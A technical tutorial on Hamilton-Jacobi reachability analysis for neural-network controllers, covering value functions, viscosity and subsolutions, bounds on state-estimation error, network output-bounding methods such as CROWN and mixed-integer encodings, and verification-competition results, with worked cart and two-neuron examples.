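# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis of neural network controllers and the limits of its approximations

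## Reachable sets, value functions and the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis finds every state from which a moving system can end in failure within a given time. The user supplies a model of the motion, a set of failure states, and bounds on whatever is uncertain. The result is a function over the state space whose sign separates the states that can lead to failure from those that cannot. The method grew out of the theory of pursuit games. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) list aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor flight among its applications. They identify its main weakness as the amount of computation, which on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. More recently, researchers have applied the method to systems controlled by neural networks.

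A system controlled by a neural network runs in a loop. Sensors and software produce an estimate x̂ of the true state x. The controller, a trained network with fixed weights, maps that estimate to a command u = π(x̂). The command acts on the physical system, called the plant, whose state changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where d stands for disturbances such as wind or wheel slip. The new state then gives a new estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies a rover that drives at 1 metre per second among round obstacles. A network sets the rover's turning rate from its estimated position and heading, and in the dark the error in each position coordinate can grow by 0.1 metres every second.

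Whether the rover can hit an obstacle depends on which commands the network can output, over all the estimates possible at a given state, and on which states the plant can reach under those commands. The range of commands alone does not determine whether a collision is possible. Widely varying commands may be harmless in open ground, while a variation of a few degrees per second beside a rock may be enough for a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute which states the plant can reach, but they need the network's command set as an input, which separate tools for bounding network outputs supply.

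### Sets, tubes and the direction of time

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* that a simulation checks one trajectory at a time. With many starting states and possible disturbances, it is impossible to simulate every trajectory. Reachability analysis instead considers whole sets of trajectories, either forward or backward in time. A forward reachable tube contains every state that the system can visit up to time T from a set of initial states. If the tube does not intersect the failure set, those initial states are safe. A backward reachable tube contains every state from which the system can enter the failure set by time T. It therefore classifies all starting states as safe or unsafe at once, and Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually compute this tube for safety problems.

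Tubes differ from reachable sets, which concern a single instant. Picture a cart that rolls left along a line at 0.6 metres per second, with a pothole between x = −0.3 and x = 0. Carts that start between 0.9 and 1.2 are in the pothole exactly 2 seconds later, so those positions make up the backward reachable set. A cart that starts at 0.5 is not among them: on paper it enters the hole after 0.83 seconds, leaves it after 1.33, and is at −0.7 when the clock stops. The tube counts entry at any time up to 2 seconds, so it runs from −0.3 to 1.2 and includes that cart. For safety one plainly wants the tube. (Usage varies. Mitchell and colleagues compute a tube and call it a reachable set.)

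The second choice in the definition is whether to treat the controller as free or fixed, and it matters more for neural networks. Much of the literature, including *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) and *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026), defines the backward reachable tube through a game, as the set of states from which the disturbance can force failure despite the best possible control. This suits an engineer who is still choosing a controller. When a given network is being tested, the only free inputs are the disturbance and the error in the state estimate, so the relevant tube is the set of states from which some allowed combination of the two makes that network fail. This tube is at least as large as the game's, since no network can do better than the best possible controller. Computing the game's tube therefore shows that a safe controller exists for the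 states outside it, but doesn't show that the network is safe there.

In both versions the disturbance takes its worst allowed value at every instant, because the tube has to account for every signal within the bounds, including the most damaging one. This makes the analysis somewhat pessimistic. Mitchell and colleagues note that uncertain model parameters, treated in this way, can change from one moment to the next, which is too harsh for a quantity such as mass that is unknown but constant. That error is conservative, but if a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, the tube carries no guarantee.

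### From yes or no to a number

Whether a trajectory enters the failure set is a yes-or-no matter, and one cannot differentiate a yes or a no. The way round this is to measure how close the trajectory comes. Take a failure function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly on the failure set. The usual choice is signed distance: the distance to the failure set from outside, and minus the depth inside it. The value function V(x, t) is then the lowest value that l takes along the trajectory from state x between time t and the horizon T, under the worst allowed inputs:

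V(x, t) = min over allowed inputs of [ min over τ in [t, T] of l(x(τ)) ]

If V(x, 0) ≤ 0, some allowed trajectory from x touches the failure set, so x belongs to the tube and is unsafe. If V(x, 0) > 0, no allowed trajectory does, and x is safe. When V is based on signed distance, a value of 0.4 means that even the worst trajectory misses the failure set by 0.4 metres. Papers about reaching a goal use V ≤ 0 for the desirable states, so it is worth checking which kind of problem a formula belongs to before copying it.

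Any computed tube will differ somewhat from the true one, and the direction of the difference matters most. A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe state safe, which means that its tube contains the true tube. It is *conservative* to the extent that it declares safe states unsafe. A method that declares every state unsafe is sound but too conservative to be useful. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of tolerable conservatism. They ran about 1,600 examples with recorded air traffic data from the control centre in Oakland, flagging a conflict whenever one aircraft lay in another's tube. They reported that the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. That is a good record, but results on past traffic cannot prove soundness.

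### Deriving the equation

Computing V directly from its definition would require searching over every possible input signal, which is infeasible. Dynamic programming replaces that search with a condition that V must satisfy at each state and time.

Cut the remaining time at t + δ, a moment after the start. The lowest value of l over the whole stretch is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest value during the first δ seconds, and the lowest value after that. If the inputs continue to be the worst possible from t + δ onwards, the later number is, by definition, V at the state the system has got to. Hence

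V(x, t) = min over allowed inputs of min{ lowest l on [t, t + δ], V(x(t + δ), t + δ) }

*Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) proves a relation of this form for a closely related problem in which the signs are reversed. Three facts follow from this relation.

First, V(x, t) ≤ l(x), because the present moment is part of the trajectory.

Next, V(x, t) ≤ V(x(t + δ), t + δ) whatever the inputs do, so V never falls along an allowed trajectory. For small δ, the change in V along a trajectory is about δ · (∂V/∂t + ∇V · f), where ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. That expression must be zero or positive for every allowed input, and so also for the worst one. Write H for the worst case of the part that depends on the inputs:

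H(x, ∇V) = min of ∇V · f(x, u, d) over the disturbances d and the commands u that the network can give at x

This is the Hamiltonian H, the worst rate at which the plant's motion changes V. (In the game version, a maximum over u replaces the minimum.) The condition becomes ∂V/∂t + H ≥ 0.

Finally, at least one of the two inequalities is an equality. Either V(x, t) equals l(x), or it is strictly below l(x). In the second case, the closest approach to failure lies in the future, so for small enough δ it cannot occur in the first stretch of the trajectory, and the minimum must come from the term V(x(t + δ), t + δ). Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides, dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero then gives ∂V/∂t + H = 0.

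So ∂V/∂t + H and l − V are both at least zero, and one of them is zero. That is the same as saying that the smaller of the two is zero:

**min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)**

The condition at T holds because no time is left, so the lowest value of l is its current value. A solver starts from that known function and works backwards to t = 0. The left-hand side of the equation, evaluated for any candidate function, is called that function's residual. The name fits the notation of *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), where the equation appears as R = 0.

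The branch ∂V/∂t + H = 0 applies where the worst point on the worst-case trajectory is still ahead, and it carries values back in time along that trajectory. The branch V = l applies where the current state is the worst point. *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (2022), a paper on walking robots, explains that the term l − V makes V "memorize" the closest approach to the target. Without this term, the equation describes the reachable set at exactly time T, and the cart that crosses the pothole before T counts as safe.

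The formulation goes back at least to Lygeros (2002), *On the relation of reachability to minimum cost optimal control*, which tied reachability to control problems whose cost is the minimum of a function of the state over a horizon. A journal article, Lygeros (2004), *On reachability and minimum cost optimal control*, followed. Mitchell and colleagues treated the case of two opposed players and credit Lygeros with a completely different proof for a single player. Their equation, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, looks different from the one above. To derive it, they give the disturbance an extra input that can slow or freeze the motion. A trajectory that has entered the failure set can then be held there until T, so checking whether it enters the set at any time up to T reduces to checking whether it is in the set at T. The same paper reports that an earlier formulation of theirs gave good-looking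 numerical results but later proved unsound for some nonconvex problems.

### The equation worked by hand

The cart again rolls left at 0.6 metres per second, but the edge of a drop at x = 0 replaces the pothole. Then dx/dt = −0.6, the cart fails when x ≤ 0, and we can use l(x) = x as the failure function. There is no disturbance and only one possible command.

Starting from x at time t, the cart is at x − 0.6(τ − t) at a later time τ. Its position only decreases, so the lowest value of l comes at the very end:

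V(x, t) = x − 0.6(T − t)

For T = 2 this gives V(x, 0) = x − 1.2, so the tube is x ≤ 1.2. A cart that starts at 1.2 reaches the edge exactly at time T, while one that starts at 1.3 is still 0.1 metres short of it, so V(1.3, 0) = 0.1.

V satisfies the equation. Its time derivative is 0.6 and its gradient is 1, so H = 1 · (−0.6) = −0.6 and ∂V/∂t + H = 0. The other term in the minimum, l − V = 0.6(T − t), is never negative, so the minimum is zero, as required. At t = T the formula reduces to V = x = l.

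If the cart is turned round, so that dx/dt = +0.6, the other branch applies. The cart is closest to the edge at the start, so V = x at all times and l − V = 0. The other term, ∂V/∂t + H = 0 + 0.6, is allowed to be positive. The tube is just the failure set, x ≤ 0.

If the network's command could be any leftward speed between 0.4 and 0.6, the tube would still be x ≤ 1.2, because the gradient of V would still be 1 and the minimum in H would occur at a velocity of −0.6. But if a faulty bounding tool gave a top speed of 0.5, the equation would return x ≤ 1.0 with no indication of the error, and carts starting between 1.0 and 1.2 could go over the edge.

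### Kinks, and what counts as a solution

The derivation assumed that V is differentiable, but often it is not differentiable everywhere. Mitchell and colleagues note that kinks can appear even where the dynamics and the failure function are smooth, and a small example shows how.

If the cart is on a short track with a drop at both ends, failure means |x| ≥ 1, and we can use the smooth failure function l(x) = 1 − x². The motor is off, and gusts push the cart either way at up to 0.1 metres per second. The worst gust blows towards the nearer end. With 2 seconds left, it moves the cart 0.2 metres, so V = 1 − (|x| + 0.2)². The slope of V is +0.4 just left of the centre and −0.4 just right of it. At the centre, both directions are equally bad, so the worst trajectory is not unique, and V has a peak where it is not differentiable.

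Near the centre, on either side of the peak, ∂V/∂t is 0.04 and H is −0.1 · 0.4 = −0.04, so the equation holds. At the peak itself, averaging the two slopes gives H = 0 and a residual of 0.04, although V is correct. A nonzero residual at a kink can therefore be an artefact of how the slope was measured.

Could one simply ignore the kinks and ask for the equation everywhere else? No, because wrong functions pass that test as well. Keep the gusts, but remove the drops, so that nothing can fail and l = 1 everywhere. The true value function is V = 1. Yet the function

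W(x, t) = min{ 1, 1 + 10(|x| − 0.1(T − t)) }

also equals l at time T and also satisfies the equation at every point off its creases. With 2 seconds left it is zero or negative for |x| ≤ 0.1, so it marks a stretch of perfectly safe track as unsafe.

Mathematicians exclude false solutions such as W by requiring a *viscosity solution*. Where V has no derivatives, the definition uses the derivatives of smooth functions φ that touch V at that point. The resulting residual must be at least zero if φ touches V from above, and at most zero if φ touches from below. The true V on the windy track meets both conditions. Any smooth function that touches its peak from above has a slope p between −0.4 and 0.4, so 0.04 − 0.1|p| ≥ 0, and no smooth function can touch the peak from below. W violates the second condition because it has a sharp valley at x = 0, where a smooth function with zero slope in x can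 touch it from below and give a residual of 1.

Margellos and Lygeros prove, for their mirrored problem, that the value function is the unique viscosity solution. Their proof assumes that the inputs come from closed and bounded sets, and that the dynamics and the functions describing the sets are bounded and do not change arbitrarily fast with the state. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) extends the result to sets that move over time. The solution is also continuous, which makes it easier to approximate.

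### When the equation holds only approximately

Grids and trained networks only approximate V, and their residuals are not exactly zero, so we need to determine what can still be concluded from them.

An approximate solution can still be quite informative about V if its errors all have the right sign. A candidate W errs on the cautious side if it satisfies W ≤ l and ∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W) ≥ 0 everywhere. These are the two inequalities from the derivation, without the requirement that one of them be an equality. Such a W is called a *subsolution*, and by the *comparison principle* it lies at or below V everywhere. *ConDR* (2026), which trains networks to satisfy these conditions, states them with time running backwards from the horizon, so the time derivative there has the opposite sign.

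For a smooth W the proof takes three lines. The inequality on the derivatives means that W never falls along an allowed trajectory. So W(x, t) is at most W at any later point of any such trajectory, and there W is at most l. W(x, t) is therefore no greater than any value that l takes on any allowed trajectory, and V(x, t) is the lowest of those values. Functions with kinks need the viscosity machinery, and *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) refers to a comparison principle for equations of this kind. (It puts a minus sign in front of the whole expression, so "cautious" there means zero or negative.)

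If W lies at or below V, then W is zero or negative wherever V is, so the tube computed from W contains the true tube and the result is sound, however crude W may be. In the example of the cart and the drop, with T = 2, the candidate W = x − 0.7(T − t) has ∂W/∂t + H = 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1. It gives the tube x ≤ 1.4, which is sound but includes 0.2 metres of safe track. For the candidate W = x − 0.5(T − t), the same sum is −0.1, and the tube is x ≤ 1.0, which leaves out some carts that will fall. The two errors in the drift branch are equal in absolute size, so an error measure that squares them does not distinguish the safe candidate from the dangerous one.

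Requiring the inequality to hold everywhere is demanding, since W may decrease along a trajectory that crosses even one small region where it fails, but the requirement can be relaxed slightly. *A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Approach to Ellipsoidal Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2024) shows, for reachable sets of linear systems, that a function that is a subsolution only where it is positive still yields an over-approximation. The trajectory argument gives the same result for tubes, because if W starts positive, it cannot decrease while it is positive, so it never reaches zero, and l stays positive too. A verifier therefore has to check the inequalities only where W is positive, which are the states classified as safe.

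## From an input distribution to a set of control commands

The minimum in the Hamiltonian is taken over every command the network can give at a state x. To find those commands, an engineer chooses a set of estimates x̂ that the network might receive when the true state is x, then bounds the network's output over that set. Choosing the set means replacing a distribution with a set, and if it leaves out estimates that occur, the analysis can label an unsafe state safe. The bounding step is a calculation on a fixed function, and if the software is correct, its errors only make the analysis more cautious.

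### Cutting a distribution to a set

State estimators typically make small errors often and large ones rarely. A worst-case analysis cannot use these frequencies because it takes only a set of allowed errors as input.

The set is sometimes obvious, as with a sensor that rounds to the nearest centimetre, whose rounding error never exceeds half a centimetre. This sensor fits the assumption in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) that the range of the measurement noise is known, though its distribution within that range is not. Gaussian noise violates the assumption because it has no largest value. The error of a network that estimates position from camera images is also hard to bound in practice, because nobody knows which image will produce the largest error.

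The usual substitute is a coverage bound. The engineer runs the estimator on test data with known true states, records the errors, and picks a bound ē that contains a chosen fraction of them, called the coverage. The possible estimates at x then form the box from x − ē to x + ē. Lin and colleagues did this with simulated runway images for a taxiing aircraft, whose starting state they could verify as safe up to a coverage of 0.9968. They regard the bounded error as no loss of generality, because a large enough bound will contain every error met in deployment. This is true in principle, but the engineer does not know those errors in advance, and a bound wide enough to contain them beyond doubt may put every state in the tube.

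A coverage figure does not show how large the errors beyond the bound are. At 99.7% coverage, the estimates in the other three frames per thousand could be off by slightly more than the bound or by the width of the runway. Coverage is also an average over conditions, so a bound that fails constantly at dusk can still cover 99.7% of a data set with few dusk images. If position and heading have separate bounds that each hold in 99.7% of frames, both bounds are guaranteed to hold together in only 99.4% of frames.

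The coverage percentage is also an estimate. If the true coverage were 99.7%, a test set of 1,000 independent frames would still contain no violations about 5% of the time. Establishing 99.7% coverage with 95% confidence therefore takes roughly 1,000 independent frames without a violation.

For errors within the bound, the set is conservative. The analysis treats an error that occurs once in 500 frames as if it could last for the whole run, and the corners of the box combine position and heading errors that may never occur together.

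### From one frame to a whole run

A tube is meant to contain whole runs, but the error bound's coverage applies to single frames. Suppose a controller reads 10 frames a second for 20 seconds, and the bound covers 99.7% of single-frame errors. If the errors in different frames are independent, the probability that all 200 stay within the bound is 0.997^200, or about 0.55. At least one error therefore exceeds the bound in about 45% of runs.

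In 45% of runs, the assumption behind the guarantee is false at some point, so the guarantee from the tube does not apply to those runs. The chance of a crash is lower, since one frame slightly outside the bound will usually do no harm. To keep 99% of runs within the bound, the engineer would need a per-frame coverage of about 99.995%, and about 60,000 clean independent frames to establish that coverage with the same confidence.

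Successive camera frames are rarely independent, though. A shadow that misleads the estimator in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of bad frames, 0.003 × 200 = 0.6 per run, but it does change how they are distributed across runs. If bad frames come in bursts of 20, only about 3% of runs contain any, but in those runs the estimate is typically wrong for two seconds at a stretch. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time, compared with half a metre during a single bad frame. The share of runs that break the bound can range from 0.3%, if every frame of a run is bad or none is, to 60%, if no run has more than one bad frame.

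Calculating as if frames were independent probably overstates how often a run breaks the bound, and it understates how much damage a violation can do. A better procedure is to record the largest error in each complete test run and choose the bound from those maxima. Coverage then applies to whole runs, however correlated their frames are, but the engineer needs hundreds of runs where hundreds of frames might have seemed enough.

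Correlation affects only whether the bound holds. If it does, the tube is valid for errors of any pattern, including a constant bias, because V is already computed for the worst error signal.

### Propagating a density instead

One can also keep the distribution and compute how it moves. Suppose first that only the starting state is random. Its probability density ρ then satisfies the Liouville equation,

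∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρ f) = 0,

which expresses the fact that probability travels along the trajectories and none appears or disappears on the way. Random forcing that is independent from one instant to the next adds a diffusion term, and the result is the Fokker-Planck equation. To count entry at any time up to T, the modeller again has to hold trajectories in the failure set once they have entered it.

The result is a probability of failure, which is often what an operator wants to know, though simulating many whole runs also gives one. But the calculation needs a complete model of the errors, including their correlation in time, and the answer can depend heavily on that model. For example, the earlier cart rolls towards a drop at a speed between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second. With 2 seconds to go, a cart that starts at x = 1.1 is inside the tube, because it falls if its average speed reaches 0.55.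 If the speed is uniformly distributed over its range and the cart draws one speed and keeps it, the cart falls with probability 25%. If it draws a new speed every tenth of a second, the twenty draws largely average out, and the probability is about 3 in 100,000.

Worst-case analysis classifies the state as unsafe in both cases. This is conservative for the cart whose speed fluctuates, but it does not depend on anyone having modelled the correlation correctly. A density calculation that wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 8,000. Using a density also does not avoid the growth in grid computation with dimension, because the density is another function over the whole state space.

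### Bounding the output of a small network

Once the engineer has a box of estimates, the remaining question is which commands the network can give over that box. A network with two neurons is enough to show how the main methods differ. Both neurons apply the ReLU function, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

π(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), for z in [0.5, 1.5]

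Below z = 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so π(z) = z. Above z = 1, it outputs z − 1, which cancels any further increase, so π(z) = 1. The true range of commands is therefore [0.5, 1].

*Interval arithmetic* pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. The first neuron's output lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The second neuron's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the intervals gives [0.5 − 0.5, 1.5 − 0] = [0, 1.5]. This interval is guaranteed to contain the true range, but it is three times as wide. Reaching the lower limit of 0 would require z = 0.5 in the first neuron and z = 1.5 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons having the same z, and in a deep network this loss recurs at every layer.

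*Linear relaxation* keeps track of the shared input. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines, which are functions of the neuron's input and not just numbers. Over [−0.5, 0.5], the best upper line for ReLU(y) joins the two ends of its graph: 0.5y + 0.25. For the lower line, any line αy with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Substituting y = z − 1 gives

- a lower bound on π(z) of z − (0.5z − 0.25) = 0.5z + 0.25, which is smallest at z = 0.5, where it equals 0.5;
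- an upper bound of z − α(z − 1), which is largest at z = 1.5, where it equals 1.5 − 0.5α.

With α = 0 the range is [0.5, 1.5]. With α = 1 it is [0.5, 1], which is exact. Both ranges are sound, and the neuron alone gives no reason to prefer α = 1, because the upper and lower lines enclose the same area in either case. α = 1 is better here because of what the network does with the neuron's output afterwards.

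The difference carries over to the tube. If π(z) were the cart's leftward speed in metres per second, a horizon of 2 seconds would give the tube x ≤ 2 with the exact range and x ≤ 3 with an upper limit of 1.5. A poorly chosen slope would therefore make one metre of safe track count as unsafe.

### Linear bounds for a whole network

CROWN is a widely used algorithm that applies linear relaxation to networks of any depth. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write its result as

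A_L x̂ + b_L ≤ π(x̂) ≤ A_U x̂ + b_U, for every x̂ in the box

where the matrices A and vectors b depend on the box. The algorithm first finds a range for the input of every neuron, for which interval arithmetic is good enough. It then draws two lines around each activation function over that range. Finally it works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the command, it uses the lower line where the neuron enters with a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. What remains is a linear function of x̂, whose extremes over a box are easy to read off. Interval arithmetic is the special case in which all the lines are flat.

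Jafarpour and colleagues also note that a smaller box gives tighter bounds, and that the lower and upper bounds coincide for a single point. This favours Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, where the engineer computes a separate range of commands at each grid state, over a box only as wide as the estimation error. Everett and colleagues object to methods that find the extreme commands over a whole region and apply both at every state in it, because hardly any state would receive both. Their objection has much less force when each state has its own range.

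α,β-CROWN adds two refinements. It treats the slopes α as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent. In the small network, the upper bound 1.5 − 0.5α falls steadily as α grows, so the optimiser would move α to 1 and find the exact range. In larger networks no choice of slopes may be enough, and then the algorithm branches. It picks a neuron whose input could be of either sign, considers the two cases separately, and bounds each. The β parameters build the assumption made in each case into the linear bounds.

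Branching on the second neuron removes the need for a relaxation in the small network, even if α stays at 0. When the neuron is off, π(z) = z and the range is [0.5, 1], and when it is on, π(z) = 1. The union of the two ranges is therefore exact.

Splitting the input range and using interval arithmetic on each piece also works, but more slowly. On a piece of width w above z = 1, interval arithmetic gives [1 − w, 1 + w]. Lowering the upper limit to 1.01 requires pieces 0.01 wide, or 50 of them between 1 and 1.5.

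### Exact answers and what they cost

Once every neuron's sign is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function. An exact method can therefore treat each pattern of signs in turn, and the command set comes out as a finite union of polyhedra. Some tools enumerate the pieces geometrically. Others pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. For a neuron with input y between L < 0 and U > 0 and output a, they introduce a switch s, which is 0 or 1, and impose

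a ≥ 0, a ≥ y, a ≤ U s, a ≤ y − L(1 − s)

These constraints force a = 0 when s = 0 and a = y when s = 1. If the solver lets s take any value between 0 and 1, they become a linear relaxation with the same upper line as before.

The difficulty is the number of switches. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons has up to 2^256 sign patterns, or about 10^77. Over a small box, most neurons usually keep the same sign, so far fewer patterns occur, but this isn't guaranteed. Schilling and Zimmermann report in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can map some input in one polyhedron to an output in another is NP-complete, and that Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. Unless P = NP, every exact algorithm therefore takes more than polynomial time on some networks.

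Computing an exact bound on a ReLU network's output is NP-hard, because such a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network with a single hidden layer can encode the whole problem, using one such neuron per clause and two more per variable to detect values strictly between 0 and 1. An exact bound on this network's output would reveal whether all the clauses can be satisfied together.

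Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a plant in closed loop with a ReLU controller ever reaches a target set, even when the plant's next state is just the latest command. Their networks have three inputs and three outputs and simulate a simple computer with two counters step by step, so an algorithm that decided this question would also solve the halting problem. But the proof needs an unlimited number of steps. A tube has a fixed horizon T and a solver approximates it, so the theorem does not rule out computing one.

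Another reason hardness has a mild effect on command bounds is that a branching search that runs out of time still has the best bound found so far. That bound is sound, though looser than it could be.

### How well current tools perform

Developers of these tools compare them every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each instance consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

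α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and again in 2026. In the later contest, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately plain entry called SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and optimised slopes but no branching, managed 544 proofs. Part of that gap comes from its slower hardware and from benchmarks on which it had no results, but much of it is probably due to branching.

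The best tool, α,β-CROWN, can still run out of time on large networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial on 60,000 properties of image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The tool timed out on 2,994 properties overall, and on 14.33% of those for the worst-affected network. These classifiers have thousands of inputs, whereas controllers that take a few state variables are closer to the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition's time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds.

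A Hamilton-Jacobi grid, by contrast, needs bounds for a great many boxes. Lin and colleagues bounded a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons at a million grid states in about 17 seconds on one graphics processor, or 17 microseconds per state. Spending 1,000 seconds on each state would take more than 30 years. It makes sense to use fast linear bounds almost everywhere and to branch only for states where a tighter range could change the verdict.

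Output bounds err only towards caution if the software that computes them is correct, and the competition results give some cause for concern. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum, and one for α,β-CROWN. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs. An invalid counterexample is harmless for safety because it makes a command range look wider than it is. A false proof makes the range look narrower, and the equation then leaves unsafe states out of the tube.

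False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers do not know the right answer for most instances, so they can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this, one made of 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks, and the other containing deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. An engineer can make a rougher check by drawing random estimates from a box, running the network on them, and confirming that every command lies within the computed bounds. Any command outside the bounds proves that something is wrong, but finding none rules out only gross errors. The ACT tool includes a check like this.

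Sampling should not supply the bounds themselves, because the largest command in a sample is usually below the true maximum and never above it. SobolBox, a competition entry, searches for extremes from sampled points, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Two other entries can compute bounds that hold with a stated probability, which is useful for large networks. But using such bounds in the Hamiltonian makes the resulting tube unsound in the worst-case sense.

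Rounding is a smaller source of error. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues explain that the earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers to the same instance could both count as correct. For a command range, the simple remedy is to widen it by a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Why the equation stops at the network's input

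Running the Hamilton-Jacobi method through the network itself achieves nothing, although it is possible. A network is a sequence of steps, so it can be treated as another dynamical system, with the layer number in place of time.

Let h₀ = x̂ be the input, let hₖ be the values after layer k, and let the last of these, after layer K, be the command. Take a function l that is positive for acceptable commands. Only the final command matters, so there is no minimum over intermediate layers, and the value function follows from

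V(h, K) = l(h), and V(hₖ, k) = V(hₖ₊₁, k + 1)

Working back to the input gives V(x̂, 0) = l(π(x̂)). Evaluating the value function at an input therefore only requires running the network once and applying l to the result, which can be done without Hamilton-Jacobi theory.

Dynamic programming is useful for the plant because the disturbance can change at every instant. No disturbance enters between the layers of a fixed network, so all the uncertainty is in its input x̂, and dynamic programming does not remove the search over x̂. In the two-neuron network, suppose that commands above 0.9 are unacceptable, so that l(u) = 0.9 − u. Then V is 0.4 at z = 0.5 and −0.1 at z = 1, and each value takes one evaluation to compute. Determining whether V is negative anywhere in [0.5, 1.5] is the original bounding problem, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

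Storing V on a grid over a hidden layer would not help, and the grid would be too large to store. A layer of 128 neurons has 128 dimensions, so a grid with only two points per dimension would have 2^128 nodes, or about 3 × 10^38. A grid over the rover's three state variables, with 100 points each, has a million nodes.

Linear relaxation can be seen as the workable version of this idea. CROWN also starts from a function at the output and carries it back towards the input. At each layer, it replaces the function with a linear one that lies at or below it for all values the layer can take. The result at the input is a lower bound on V(x̂, 0), which is sound for the same reason as a subsolution. A linear function on a layer of 128 neurons needs only 129 coefficients.

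## Putting the network controller into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

A trained network leaves no command to choose, so the maximum over commands in the game's Hamiltonian disappears. The network's output at a true state x depends only on the error e in the estimate x̂ = x + e, and this error joins the disturbance under the minimum:

**H(x, ∇V) = min of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) over errors e in E and disturbances d in D**

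E and D are the sets of allowed errors and disturbances. The rest of the equation stays the same, so software written for the game needs only a new routine for H.

Estimation error fits into the equation this easily only because the controller is fixed, so each pair of x and e determines exactly one command. In the game, the player who picks the command knows the true state. A player who saw only x̂ would have to pick one command that works for every state consistent with that estimate, and the best choice could also depend on earlier estimates. A value function of x alone cannot represent this, and Lin and colleagues leave the problem for future work.

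### Why the minimum is hard to find

If the estimates are perfect, the network adds almost no computation, because the solver runs it once at each grid state, stores π(x), and minimises over d alone.

When the state estimate can have any error e in E, the solver must find the minimum of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) over E. This expression can have many local minima in e, so a search may stop at one that is not the lowest. The search must also be fast, because the solver computes H at every grid state and every time step.

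If gradient descent or random sampling misses the worst error, it overestimates H, just as sampling underestimates a range of commands. The tube then leaves out unsafe states, which is a more serious problem than the computation required.

The same shortcut is harmless in the game. In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) needed a reference safe set for a tiltrotor aircraft whose Hamiltonian is hard to maximise, so they tried a finite list of commands and took the best. Leaving a command off the list can only lower the maximum, which makes the approximation cautious. But if an engineer reuses that routine for a fixed controller, with errors in place of commands, the approximation becomes dangerous.

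### Replacing the network with its command set

The way round the search is to forget the errors and keep only the commands that they can cause. Let U(x) be any set that contains every command π(x + e) for e in E, such as a range from a bounding tool. Define

H_low(x, ∇V) = min of ∇V · f(x, u, d) over u in U(x) and d in D

H_low is the minimum over all the values considered for H, and possibly others, so H_low ≤ H. If U(x) is exactly the network's command set, the two are equal, because the error affects the plant only through the command. Replacing the network with a set of commands therefore makes the result conservative only if U(x) contains commands that the network never gives.

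The tube stays sound because a larger set of commands allows more trajectories, including all the real ones, and adding trajectories cannot raise the lowest value of l. The same result follows from the equation. If W solves it with H_low, then W ≤ l and ∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W) ≥ ∂W/∂t + H_low(x, ∇W) ≥ 0, so W is a subsolution of the original equation and lies at or below V.

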